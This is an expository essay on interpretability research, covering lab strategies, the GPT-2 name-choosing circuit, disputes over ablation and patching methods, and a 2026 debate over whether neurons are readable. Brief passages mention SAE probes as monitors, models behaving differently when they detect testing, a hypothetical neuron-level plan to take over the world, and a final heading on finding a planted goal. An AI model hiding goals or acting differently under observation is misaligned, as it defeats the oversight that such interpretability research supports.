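
### What the other laboratories did

Anthropic continued to use methods derived from the SAE. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to reproduce what a layer computes from its input. Researchers can link transcoder latents into a diagram of how one piece of information leads to the next. Gao counts this work as ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour, compared with his own, to study much larger models. Google DeepMind also praises Anthropic for pragmatic work. It says that Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic follows its curiosity with probes, steering and SAE features, and finds objective tasks helpful mainly as a final check. Lindsey worries that setting a task too early would keep his team from finding anything interesting.

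At OpenAI, Gao and his colleagues trained new models whose weights are mostly zero, so that each part connects to few others. He reports that about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (single numbers inside an attention head) can explain a simple behaviour in such a model. A well-known GPT-2 circuit for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao concedes that the comparison favours his models because he built them to be simple. Parts picked at random from them are also generally much harder to interpret than the parts in his chosen circuits. He adds that his essay does not represent the views of OpenAI's whole team. Two other OpenAI researchers had meanwhile tested a practical use of SAE probes, as monitors.

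Goodfire argued for more ambition. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) estimates that the world has fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers and calls for "radically more investment". The company has kept SAEs as working tools. In its 2026 essay, it uses one to show what a model would learn from a text that solves maths problems in pirate slang. For each latent *j* it computes

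score*ⱼ* = average over tokens *t* of *hⱼ*(*t*) × (**d***ⱼ* · **g**(*t*))

where *hⱼ*(*t*) is the latent's activity, **d***ⱼ* is its dictionary direction, and **g**(*t*) is the gradient, which measures how the training loss would change if the activations changed slightly. A large score, positive or negative, suggests that training on the text would affect whatever the latent stands for. Latents for mathematics and pirate talk both stood out, as did one for phrases beginning with "So". Goodfire wants to let developers keep the mathematics and discard the rest. It found that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, since the model learns to talk like a pirate by another route, and claims that other algorithms avoid this.

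Goodfire is not committed to SAEs, though. It says they miss curved structures in a model's activations, and in May 2026 it published a study of that problem and another on breaking down a model's weights instead of its activations. It also judges success much as DeepMind does, by whether interpretability tools make training produce the desired result.

DeepMind's later work fits the plan it announced. In informal updates, Engels and other members of the team report that simple AI agents can reliably find differences in behaviour between models. The team also traces many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model learns from example answers. In another update, Rajamanoharan and co-authors question the assumption that models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. This work examines what models do and where they learned it, and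 none of it requires a dictionary of features.

### What a change of priorities is evidence of

A team's estimate of how much time it has can lead it to abandon a method that works or persist with one that doesn't. Suppose two teams agree on everything about interpretability. Both think complete reverse-engineering has a 20 percent chance of success, would take ten years and would be worth 10 units if it arrived before dangerous AI did. Both think a pragmatic project has a 60 percent chance of success, would be worth 2 units and will certainly be finished in time. The pragmatic project then has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Reverse-engineering has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 × *p* = 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that dangerous AI is more than ten years away. A team that puts *p* at 0.8 should choose reverse-engineering, and a team that puts it at 0.3 should choose the pragmatic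 project.

DeepMind's team gives weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive within two to five years, and wants its work to be useful within about ten. It would favour frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away, so short timelines are not its only reason for them. The team also prefers neglected subjects, and says that a researcher can have far more impact by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs, because fewer people have worked on reasoning models. That would be a reason to leave SAE research even if SAEs worked well. When choosing projects, the team also considered advantages such as its access to Gemini's training records, which most academics cannot study.

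The team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't verify that, but the decision goes against some of the team's interests, since it had spent most of 2024 on SAEs and published a large collection of them. Goodfire's optimism deserves more caution, because the company sells interpretability and would benefit from the investment it calls for. Academics are under pressure too. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes a field used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal, which gives everyone in it a reason to want visible results.

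The announcements add little evidence beyond the experiments that prompted them. They would have been stronger evidence if the laboratories had said beforehand which results would make them give up a method or continue with it. DeepMind now asks its researchers to set a time limit before they start exploring and to look for a proxy task when the time runs out. This commits them to a date for the decision, but they can still choose the task after seeing what they have found.

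## A circuit in GPT-2 and the dispute over what interventions prove

The GPT-2 circuit that Gao compared with his sparse models is probably the most studied circuit in any language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use the task as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), and critics have tried out many of their objections to circuits on it. An explanation of this kind predicts how changing a particular component will change the model's answer, and researchers disagree about how much a successful prediction proves.

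### How the circuit picks a name

The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. To complete such a sentence, it is enough to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this. At a given token, a head gives weights to earlier tokens and copies information from those with the highest weights.

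At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* do the same by attending to "went", where *previous token heads* have stored that the preceding word was "John". At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) read the record from the second "John" and steer the *name mover heads* away from that name, so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. *Negative name mover heads* lower the score of whichever name they attend to, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident. *Backup name mover heads* take over the copying if the regular name movers are missing.

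Wang and colleagues found these heads by *path patching*. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced one head's direct effect on one later component with the effect it had in a sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that connection mattered.

Path patching doesn't show what a head does, so the researchers tested the roles separately. For instance, the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads might pass on the name "John" or only its position. Patching the S-inhibition heads themselves reduced the preference for the right name. Altering the position information had at least 88 percent of that effect, while altering the name but keeping its position had less than 8 percent. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, in which researchers state what operation a component performs and predict both what should change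 and what shouldn't.

The explanation also predicts more errors when both names are repeated, since the model is supposed to find the answer by discarding repeated names. When Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Mentioning John a third time instead left the error rate at 0.4 percent. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

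### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three numerical tests. Each uses the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The full model *M* averages 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. To measure a circuit *C*, the researchers ablate everything outside it by replacing each outside head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference that remains.

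*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the model:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for the same task and either one is enough. A researcher who found only one of them would get a perfect faithfulness score. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads:

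|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of heads in *C*

If *K* is the whole circuit the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing of that circuit, but the model still has its other circuit, so the gap is large.

*Minimality* requires every head *v* in the circuit to make a difference in at least one situation:

|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| should be large for some *K*

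The circuit passed this test only weakly, because some heads changed the logit difference by as little as 1 percent. It failed the hardest version of the completeness test, which searched for the sets of heads with the largest gaps because the 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but the search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. Wang and colleagues report that most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and that they could not say what the sets had in common.

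They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so a researcher choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked it. But it was the worse explanation, because it was clearly less complete when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

### How the kind of ablation changes the score

The 87 percent also depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in such a measurement, and the seven earlier works they compared each combined them differently. On the same circuit, other reasonable choices gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. One choice was whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit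 in terms of connections but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit, which matches the original claim better, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did.

The circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the percentage is calculated. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, for an average of 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. The average also hides large differences between sentences, a few of which score in the tens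 of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average close to 100 percent while scoring far too high on some sentences and far too low on others.

Some of this variation makes sense, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its correct circuit was supposedly known too. The program computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position is part of the task. An earlier study had counted it as part of the correct circuit, then tested three circuit-finding algorithms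 that relied on patching, and none fully recovered that circuit. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to run the algorithms.

This defence doesn't cover the order in which someone averages the results, because that isn't a question about the model. It also means that "the circuit for this task" is incomplete until researchers say which ablation they mean. They could make that choice before measuring, with little extra effort.

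### When other components compensate

Ablation tests also rely on the rest of the model behaving as before. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because eight backup heads took over. That result alone would have made the heads that normally produce the answer look almost irrelevant.

The researchers guessed that this came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that the network benefits from having backup components. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between attention layers in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of the model's training data. When many of the later-layer heads were removed individually, other components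 partly compensated. If a head directly adds 2 to the right answer's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, ablation understates the head's normal contribution by three quarters.

Removing a component can also make it look more necessary than it is. Hu and colleagues cite a song region in the zebra finch brain. Suddenly silencing the region disrupts singing, but birds that permanently lose it recover their song, apparently because the sudden silencing had thrown other circuits off balance. Either way, the result reflects both the missing part and how the rest of the system reacts.

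One remedy is to remove the suspected substitutes as well. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain area that mice use to plan movements. After researchers briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced it in both, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move, which suggested that each side could restore the other. The equivalent in GPT-2 would be to remove the name movers and their backups together. Wang and colleagues' completeness test generalizes this idea, but someone has to find the right set to remove.

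### A dormant pathway

Researchers can also patch a single direction instead of a whole head. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses training to find a direction along which patching makes the model behave as if some fact about its input had changed. If **b** is the activation vector to be changed, **a** is the vector from another input, and **v** is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

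**b** + (**v**·**a** − **v**·**b**)**v**

This replaces **b**'s value along **v** with the other input's value and leaves everything at right angles to **v** unchanged. If the output changes as expected, the obvious conclusion is that the model stores the fact along **v**.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows why that can be wrong, using a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units with activations (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is the third unit plus twice the second. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is *dormant*, meaning it is zero on every input, so only the third carries the signal to the output.

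When the network runs on 1 and is patched from a run on 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), the hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as on an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the signal. The patch uses the difference in the disconnected unit's activation between the two runs to activate the dormant unit, which affects the output.

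Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They trained DAS to reverse the model's information about which name comes first, so that it would choose the wrong name. They looked in layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. One search covered the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, which Wang and colleagues had found contributed little. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. The other search covered the residual stream, through which all information at that token has to pass. After each successful patch, they removed the part of the direction that was disconnected from later computation and tried again:

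| Patch in layer 8 | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

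A fall of more than 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't itself affect the model's output, and patching the whole MLP slightly improved the model's performance. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues therefore regard the residual-stream direction as faithful and the MLP direction as an illusion. They tested both directions on new names and sentence templates, so simple overfitting is an unlikely explanation. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found an even more effective direction in its activations, which is hard to explain if such directions reflect something the MLP has learned.

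### The reply from the developers of the method

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the team that developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to the copying network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part alone gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a fifth of the original effect, so by that standard the faithful direction is an illusion too.

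The calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it defines, which requires scaling it back to length 1. The output is then 5, and the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues mistakenly write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. But their broader objection still holds, because the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The network has only one output, so the connected parts of both directions lie on the same line, and the test gives the same result for both. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the axes can make the two directions swap roles. They point out that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

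Wu and colleagues also doubt that there was any effect in GPT-2 to explain, because the MLP patch switched only 4.2 percent of answers. They warn that the logit difference can halve without mattering, for instance if the model starts out barely preferring one name. But GPT-2 started with a strong preference, with average odds of about 33 to 1, which the patch reduced to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three with an effect of this size would reliably switch the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

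The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues reran the name experiment and switched about 70 percent of answers through the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4 percent through the MLP. They and Makelov and colleagues dispute whether a patch that works through a normally dormant pathway reveals something about the model. Such a patch does show what the model can be made to do. But Makelov and colleagues are right to want more evidence for a claim about how the model normally chooses a name, because no ordinary input produces the patched activations. Lin and Liu list the absence of such pathways among the assumptions that patching studies should state. Researchers can easily check this assumption by patching the whole component as well as the direction.

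Wang and colleagues had named two S-inhibition heads in layer 8. In their reply, Wu and colleagues reported that a direction trained on either head alone switched no answers, and that using both heads together switched less than 20 percent. The position signal seems to be spread over more of the layer's heads than the circuit diagram shows.

### Several explanations that all pass

More than one explanation could pass all of these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many procedures compute XOR, including one that checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, and another that checks for the first without the second or the second without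 the first.

The researchers first searched the network for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The average circuit had about 536 valid labellings. They also worked in the other direction, taking two procedures for computing XOR and looking for neurons whose activations could stand for the intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect only if swapping activations between inputs always affected the output as the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

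As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is much larger and performs many more tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether it would have more explanations or fewer. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

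The counts somewhat overstate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so matching the network on all of them rules out few explanations. The 85 circuits had to reproduce the network's answers but did not have to pass tests like Wang and colleagues' for completeness and minimality, which would probably eliminate some. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest explanation did not leave only one. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify every part it leaves out, but they haven't shown that only one explanation would meet these requirements. They also suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

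### Mappings that can fit anything

The swapping test comes from *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm, such as whether the repeated name comes first. They also need an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into a form where one part stands for that variable. They swap that part between two inputs, translate back, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The share of swaps that succeed is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. DAS allows only linear maps, which in effect rotate the space of activations.

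The theory doesn't require linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. The proof needs two main assumptions, both fairly mild. Roughly, different inputs must produce different activations in the hidden layers, and each possible output must be reachable from some setting of those activations. The paper's definition of a match also requires the algorithm and the network to give the same answers on unaltered inputs, so the theorem concerns different internal ways of computing the same results.

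In experiments on the Mary and John task, flexible maps reached 100 percent accuracy even with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. If the activations still identify the input, a flexible map can in principle compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and set the activations to produce it. A perfect score would then reflect the map's computation more than the network's.

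Allowing only linear maps prevents this, and Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. But researchers would then miss anything a model stores in a non-linear way, and there is evidence that models store some concepts like that. Linearity also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP was linear but still misleading.

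A looser limit might work if researchers knew how complex a map to allow. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide, but they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as Pythia models trained. Researchers could therefore fit maps of the same complexity to a trained network and a random one, and count only the difference in scores as evidence that the trained network had learned the algorithm. By that reasoning, a linear map that switches 70 percent of GPT-2's answers may be better evidence than an unrestricted map that switches all of them.

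## Neurons once called unreadable and now called clean

Descriptions in words, like alignment maps, can be too flexible, because a vague enough phrase fits almost anything that activates a neuron. Interpretability researchers nevertheless use a simple test for whether a neuron is readable: whether a short description captures what it responds to. This test became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that most neurons pass it, after helping for years to persuade the field that they don't.

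### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example in the dispute is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Cammarata, Chris Olah and others, made it a standard example of polysemanticity. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers, quotes the description: "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Many researchers concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same unit.

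Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on Goodfire's website on 15 October 2026, described the same neuron as a detector of V shapes. A cat's pointed face forms a V, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also fires for V-shaped flames and that round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

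"V shapes" describes the neuron better than "cats and cars" because it also accounts for the flames and the pool tables. But Cammarata chose the examples himself, and a list of successes doesn't show how many V-shaped things fail to activate the neuron. For a stricter test, someone else could pick the images in advance, including cats seen from behind and V shapes that aren't part of animals or vehicles. The description would also have to account for the cat legs, which fit it less obviously, although a pair of legs can form a V.

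Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. The new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. The correction is sensible but weakens the claim. A neuron that responded only to V shapes should react about as strongly to a folded paper dart as to a cat's face with the same angles. If it responds more strongly to the cat, the V shape explains why cats and cars share a neuron but doesn't fully predict when the neuron is active.

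Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that he spotted the V in about five seconds, after spending thousands of hours on the model. People can evidently overlook a common property for years, yet find one very quickly when they look for it. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on his work, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, which seem unrelated but all come from Italy. That description covers the whole list, but it is correct only if the neuron also responds to Italian goods that aren't on the list and ignores Japanese sports cars.

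### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is *recursive generalization*. He thinks a neuron first learns to detect one pattern during training, then related ones. His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, unrelated things share a neuron because they rarely occur together. Cammarata helped propose both explanations, and he now thinks recursive generalization was basically right.

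He blames much of the remaining confusion on researchers' tools and descriptions. In one large language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to web addresses written in Base64, and to some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr", and the Bengali translated to "pr" words. He also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect one pose, whether of a dog or a car. *polysemanticity is a misnomer* makes a similar point about language with "tarouf", a Persian idea that takes several English words to explain. Someone who lacked the concept might think a neuron for "tarouf" had several meanings.

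The V neuron differs from the "iy" neuron, however, because cats and cars share a property that a person can check for in a new image. "Iy" and "do it yourself" are linked only through "diy", so nobody who knew that a neuron detects "iy" would predict that it also responds to "do it yourself". Knowing how the "iy" neuron developed makes its behaviour less arbitrary, but describing what it responds to still takes two parts.

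Rereading 4e:55 removes a famous example of superposition, but the hypothesis could still be true. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested whether a narrow layer becomes polysemantic when it has to imitate a wide one. The researchers trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to reproduce the outputs of a layer of 8,192 neurons, only a few of which could be active at a time. The copy was accurate, with a normalised error of 0.078. The paper presents this as a case of polysemanticity emerging under compression. Earlier tests had used features that the experimenters made up, whereas this wide layer had learned its features from ordinary text. But the small layer was trained to imitate the large one, so the experiment shows what compression can do but not how much of it happens when a model trains normally.

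Neurons could still be unreadable even if superposition turned out to be rare. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways for a neuron to respond to several things, including features that lie at right angles but don't line up with single neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons stores "cat" as the activations (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). It has as many neurons as features, and the two directions don't interfere. But both neurons respond to both concepts, so anyone who examines them one at a time will find them polysemantic.

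### What a score for a description measures

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that scored descriptions of neurons by how well a language model could predict a neuron's activity from its description alone. This prediction step is called simulation. Researchers later scored descriptions of SAE latents in much the same way.

A small invented example shows what such a score rewards. Take six passages, and suppose the "iy" neuron is fully active on three of them, which mention "Miyazaki", "diy shelves" and "do it yourself". It is inactive on a passage about hiring a plumber and on two about unrelated subjects. If the simulator applies each description perfectly, the correlations between simulated and real activity are:

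| Description | Passages predicted to be active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The letters "iy" | Miyazaki, diy | 0.71 |
| Doing your own repairs | diy, do it yourself | 0.71 |
| Repairs | diy, do it yourself, plumber | 0.33 |
| The letters "iy", or doing your own repairs | Miyazaki, diy, do it yourself | 1.00 |

A neuron can therefore score low because its description is poor, even if someone else could describe it perfectly. This supports Cammarata's view that the early results were partly due to bad tools. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) agree in *NeuronScope* that single-pass descriptions work poorly for neurons that respond to several concepts, though they consider such neurons widespread.

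The best description in the last row contains an "or", and the score doesn't penalise it. "Cat faces or the fronts of cars" could also score well if it predicted the neuron's activity accurately. Simulation tests whether a description is accurate but doesn't test whether it names one thing. To test for a single meaning, researchers would need another rule, such as a maximum length or a ban on joining unrelated conditions.

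The score penalises vagueness only if the passages include near misses. Without the plumber passage, "repairs" and "doing your own repairs" would both have a correlation of 0.67. A test that compares a neuron's strongest examples with random text will contain few near misses, so it will score broad descriptions such as "pointed things" too highly.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the scores of many units. Because a plain average ignores how often each latent is active, Smith and colleagues tried weighting each latent's score *s* by its frequency *f*, the share of tokens on which it is active:

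weighted score = Σ*f s* / Σ*f*

Suppose 90 latents each score 0.9 and are active on one token in a thousand, while ten score 0.1 and are active on one token in ten. The plain average is 0.82, but the average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.17. On a typical token, about one of the ten unreadable latents is active and usually none of the readable ones, so the weighted average better describes the active latents someone would see in an ordinary sentence.

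Weighting by frequency all but ignores a latent that is active once in a million tokens, even though that latent might be the one that matters for safety. The weighted score also depends on the text, since a latent can be common in conversations and rare on web pages. When Smith and colleagues reset some latents before training an SAE further on chat data, the weighted interpretability score could fall even though the SAE became better at detecting harmful requests.

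### From 1.7 to 90 percent

News reports present three figures together. The first two are for GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which has 307,200 neurons. The third is for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from Alibaba.

| Model and year of the figure | What Cammarata counted | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | An automatic description scored well enough, on the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
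| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 randomly chosen neurons | Just one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The first two rows describe the same network, so the neurons can't have become more readable. Sampling error can't explain the difference either, because a random sample of 500 gives a margin of only about four percentage points. The tools that produced the descriptions changed, and so did the standard for accepting them. The 2023 project required a description to predict a neuron's activity, while the 2026 count was based on whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron whose main meaning accounts for only part of its activity could fail the first test and pass the second.

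Researchers could separate the two effects by simulating the same 500 neurons from their new descriptions and scoring them by the 2023 rules. Most of the gain would come from better descriptions if the share rose to 60 percent, and from the looser standard if it rose to 5 percent.

The third figure also counts poles instead of neurons. A *pole* is one end of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. In GPT-2 a neuron's activity hardly goes below zero, so in practice each neuron has one pole. In Qwen3 the activity is the product of two numbers that the neuron computes from its input, and it can be strongly negative. A neuron might respond to legal terms at its positive end and to recipes at its negative end. That neuron has two unrelated meanings, but each of its poles counts as clean.

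If 90 percent of poles have one main job and each neuron has two poles, then 80 to 90 percent of neurons have one main job at each pole. We can't tell from this figure how many neurons have the same job, or two related jobs, at both poles. About 7 percent of poles had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Head Topics notes that these figures depend on the thresholds chosen, and Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. He also reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

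The percentages also count every pole equally, so they have the same weakness as a plain average of scores. They don't show whether the unexplained 2 to 4 percent are among the most active poles in the model or the least active.

### How loose is too loose?

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Nanda and Cammarata can disagree about the "iy" neuron, for example, without disputing any measurement. Cammarata would group a neuron's two or three meanings together, since the network presumably treats them as similar, while someone who wants to predict the neuron's activity would count them separately.

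Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than about the neuron, because it means nobody has found a good explanation yet. This is true of some neurons, as the Base64 example shows. But if critics can never rule out a later explanation, no neuron can count as evidence against him. His audit partly avoids this problem by reporting what share of poles have two jobs and what share remain unexplained. The audit would be easier to judge if he had decided beforehand how far apart two meanings must be to count as unrelated.

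A null model would help here too. Researchers could mix the strongest examples of two neurons with different accepted descriptions into one list, then give it to the people or AI tools that write the descriptions. If the describers found "one main job" in only 5 percent of such lists, a result of 90 percent on real poles would be impressive, but if they found one in 60 percent, much of that result would reflect their own ingenuity. Researchers could also audit an untrained Qwen to see how much of the readability comes from training, since descriptions scored well in the earlier experiments on random transformers even though those networks had learned nothing.

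Nanda also worries that understanding individual neurons may not reveal what they do together. In his example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with one that represents socks. Someone could describe both neurons correctly and still miss the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody could check every pair by hand, let alone larger groups.

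*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for sets of neurons that support a common computation, without naming the behaviours in advance. On 10.3 percent of held-out prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. The groups handled tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. This supports Cammarata's view in one respect, because the method worked on the model's own neurons without needing an SAE to untangle them first. It also suggests that the useful unit is often a group, though no such group passed on the other nine tenths of prompts.

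Cammarata's essay offers a partial answer by comparing a network to a crossword, in which each solved word limits what its neighbours can be. He argues that understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than picking out a single vague concept such as deception. The comparison depends on how strict the descriptions are. A wrong answer in a crossword soon clashes with the words that cross it, but a description as broad as "pointed things" would clash with very little, so a researcher could describe much of the network wrongly without noticing.

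Cammarata also suggests that whether a neuron has a single meaning is almost the wrong question. He now sees a neuron more as a gate that lets some information through and blocks other information than as a noun like "car". On this view, the V neuron's job depends on what later layers do when it fires, which a list of images that activate it can't show. Cammarata would need interventions to support such a claim, and these would bring the same difficulties as in the GPT-2 circuit.

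Some early reactions went much further than the evidence. An anonymous OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay "as a major moment in scientific history". Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* more accurately describes it as an ambitious research hypothesis with some experiments behind it, and Cammarata also calls it a working hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes individual neurons as often polysemantic and gives that as a reason to look for other units.

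The technical companion paper had not yet been published when IBTimes UK covered the dispute. On 6 November, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *AI's black box may not be so black after all* that South African experts considered the findings unverified. Outsiders can check the V neuron because InceptionV1 is public, but they can't check the 90 percent figure until they can see the sampled neurons, the descriptions and the rules for accepting them.

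## Finding a goal that was planted on purpose

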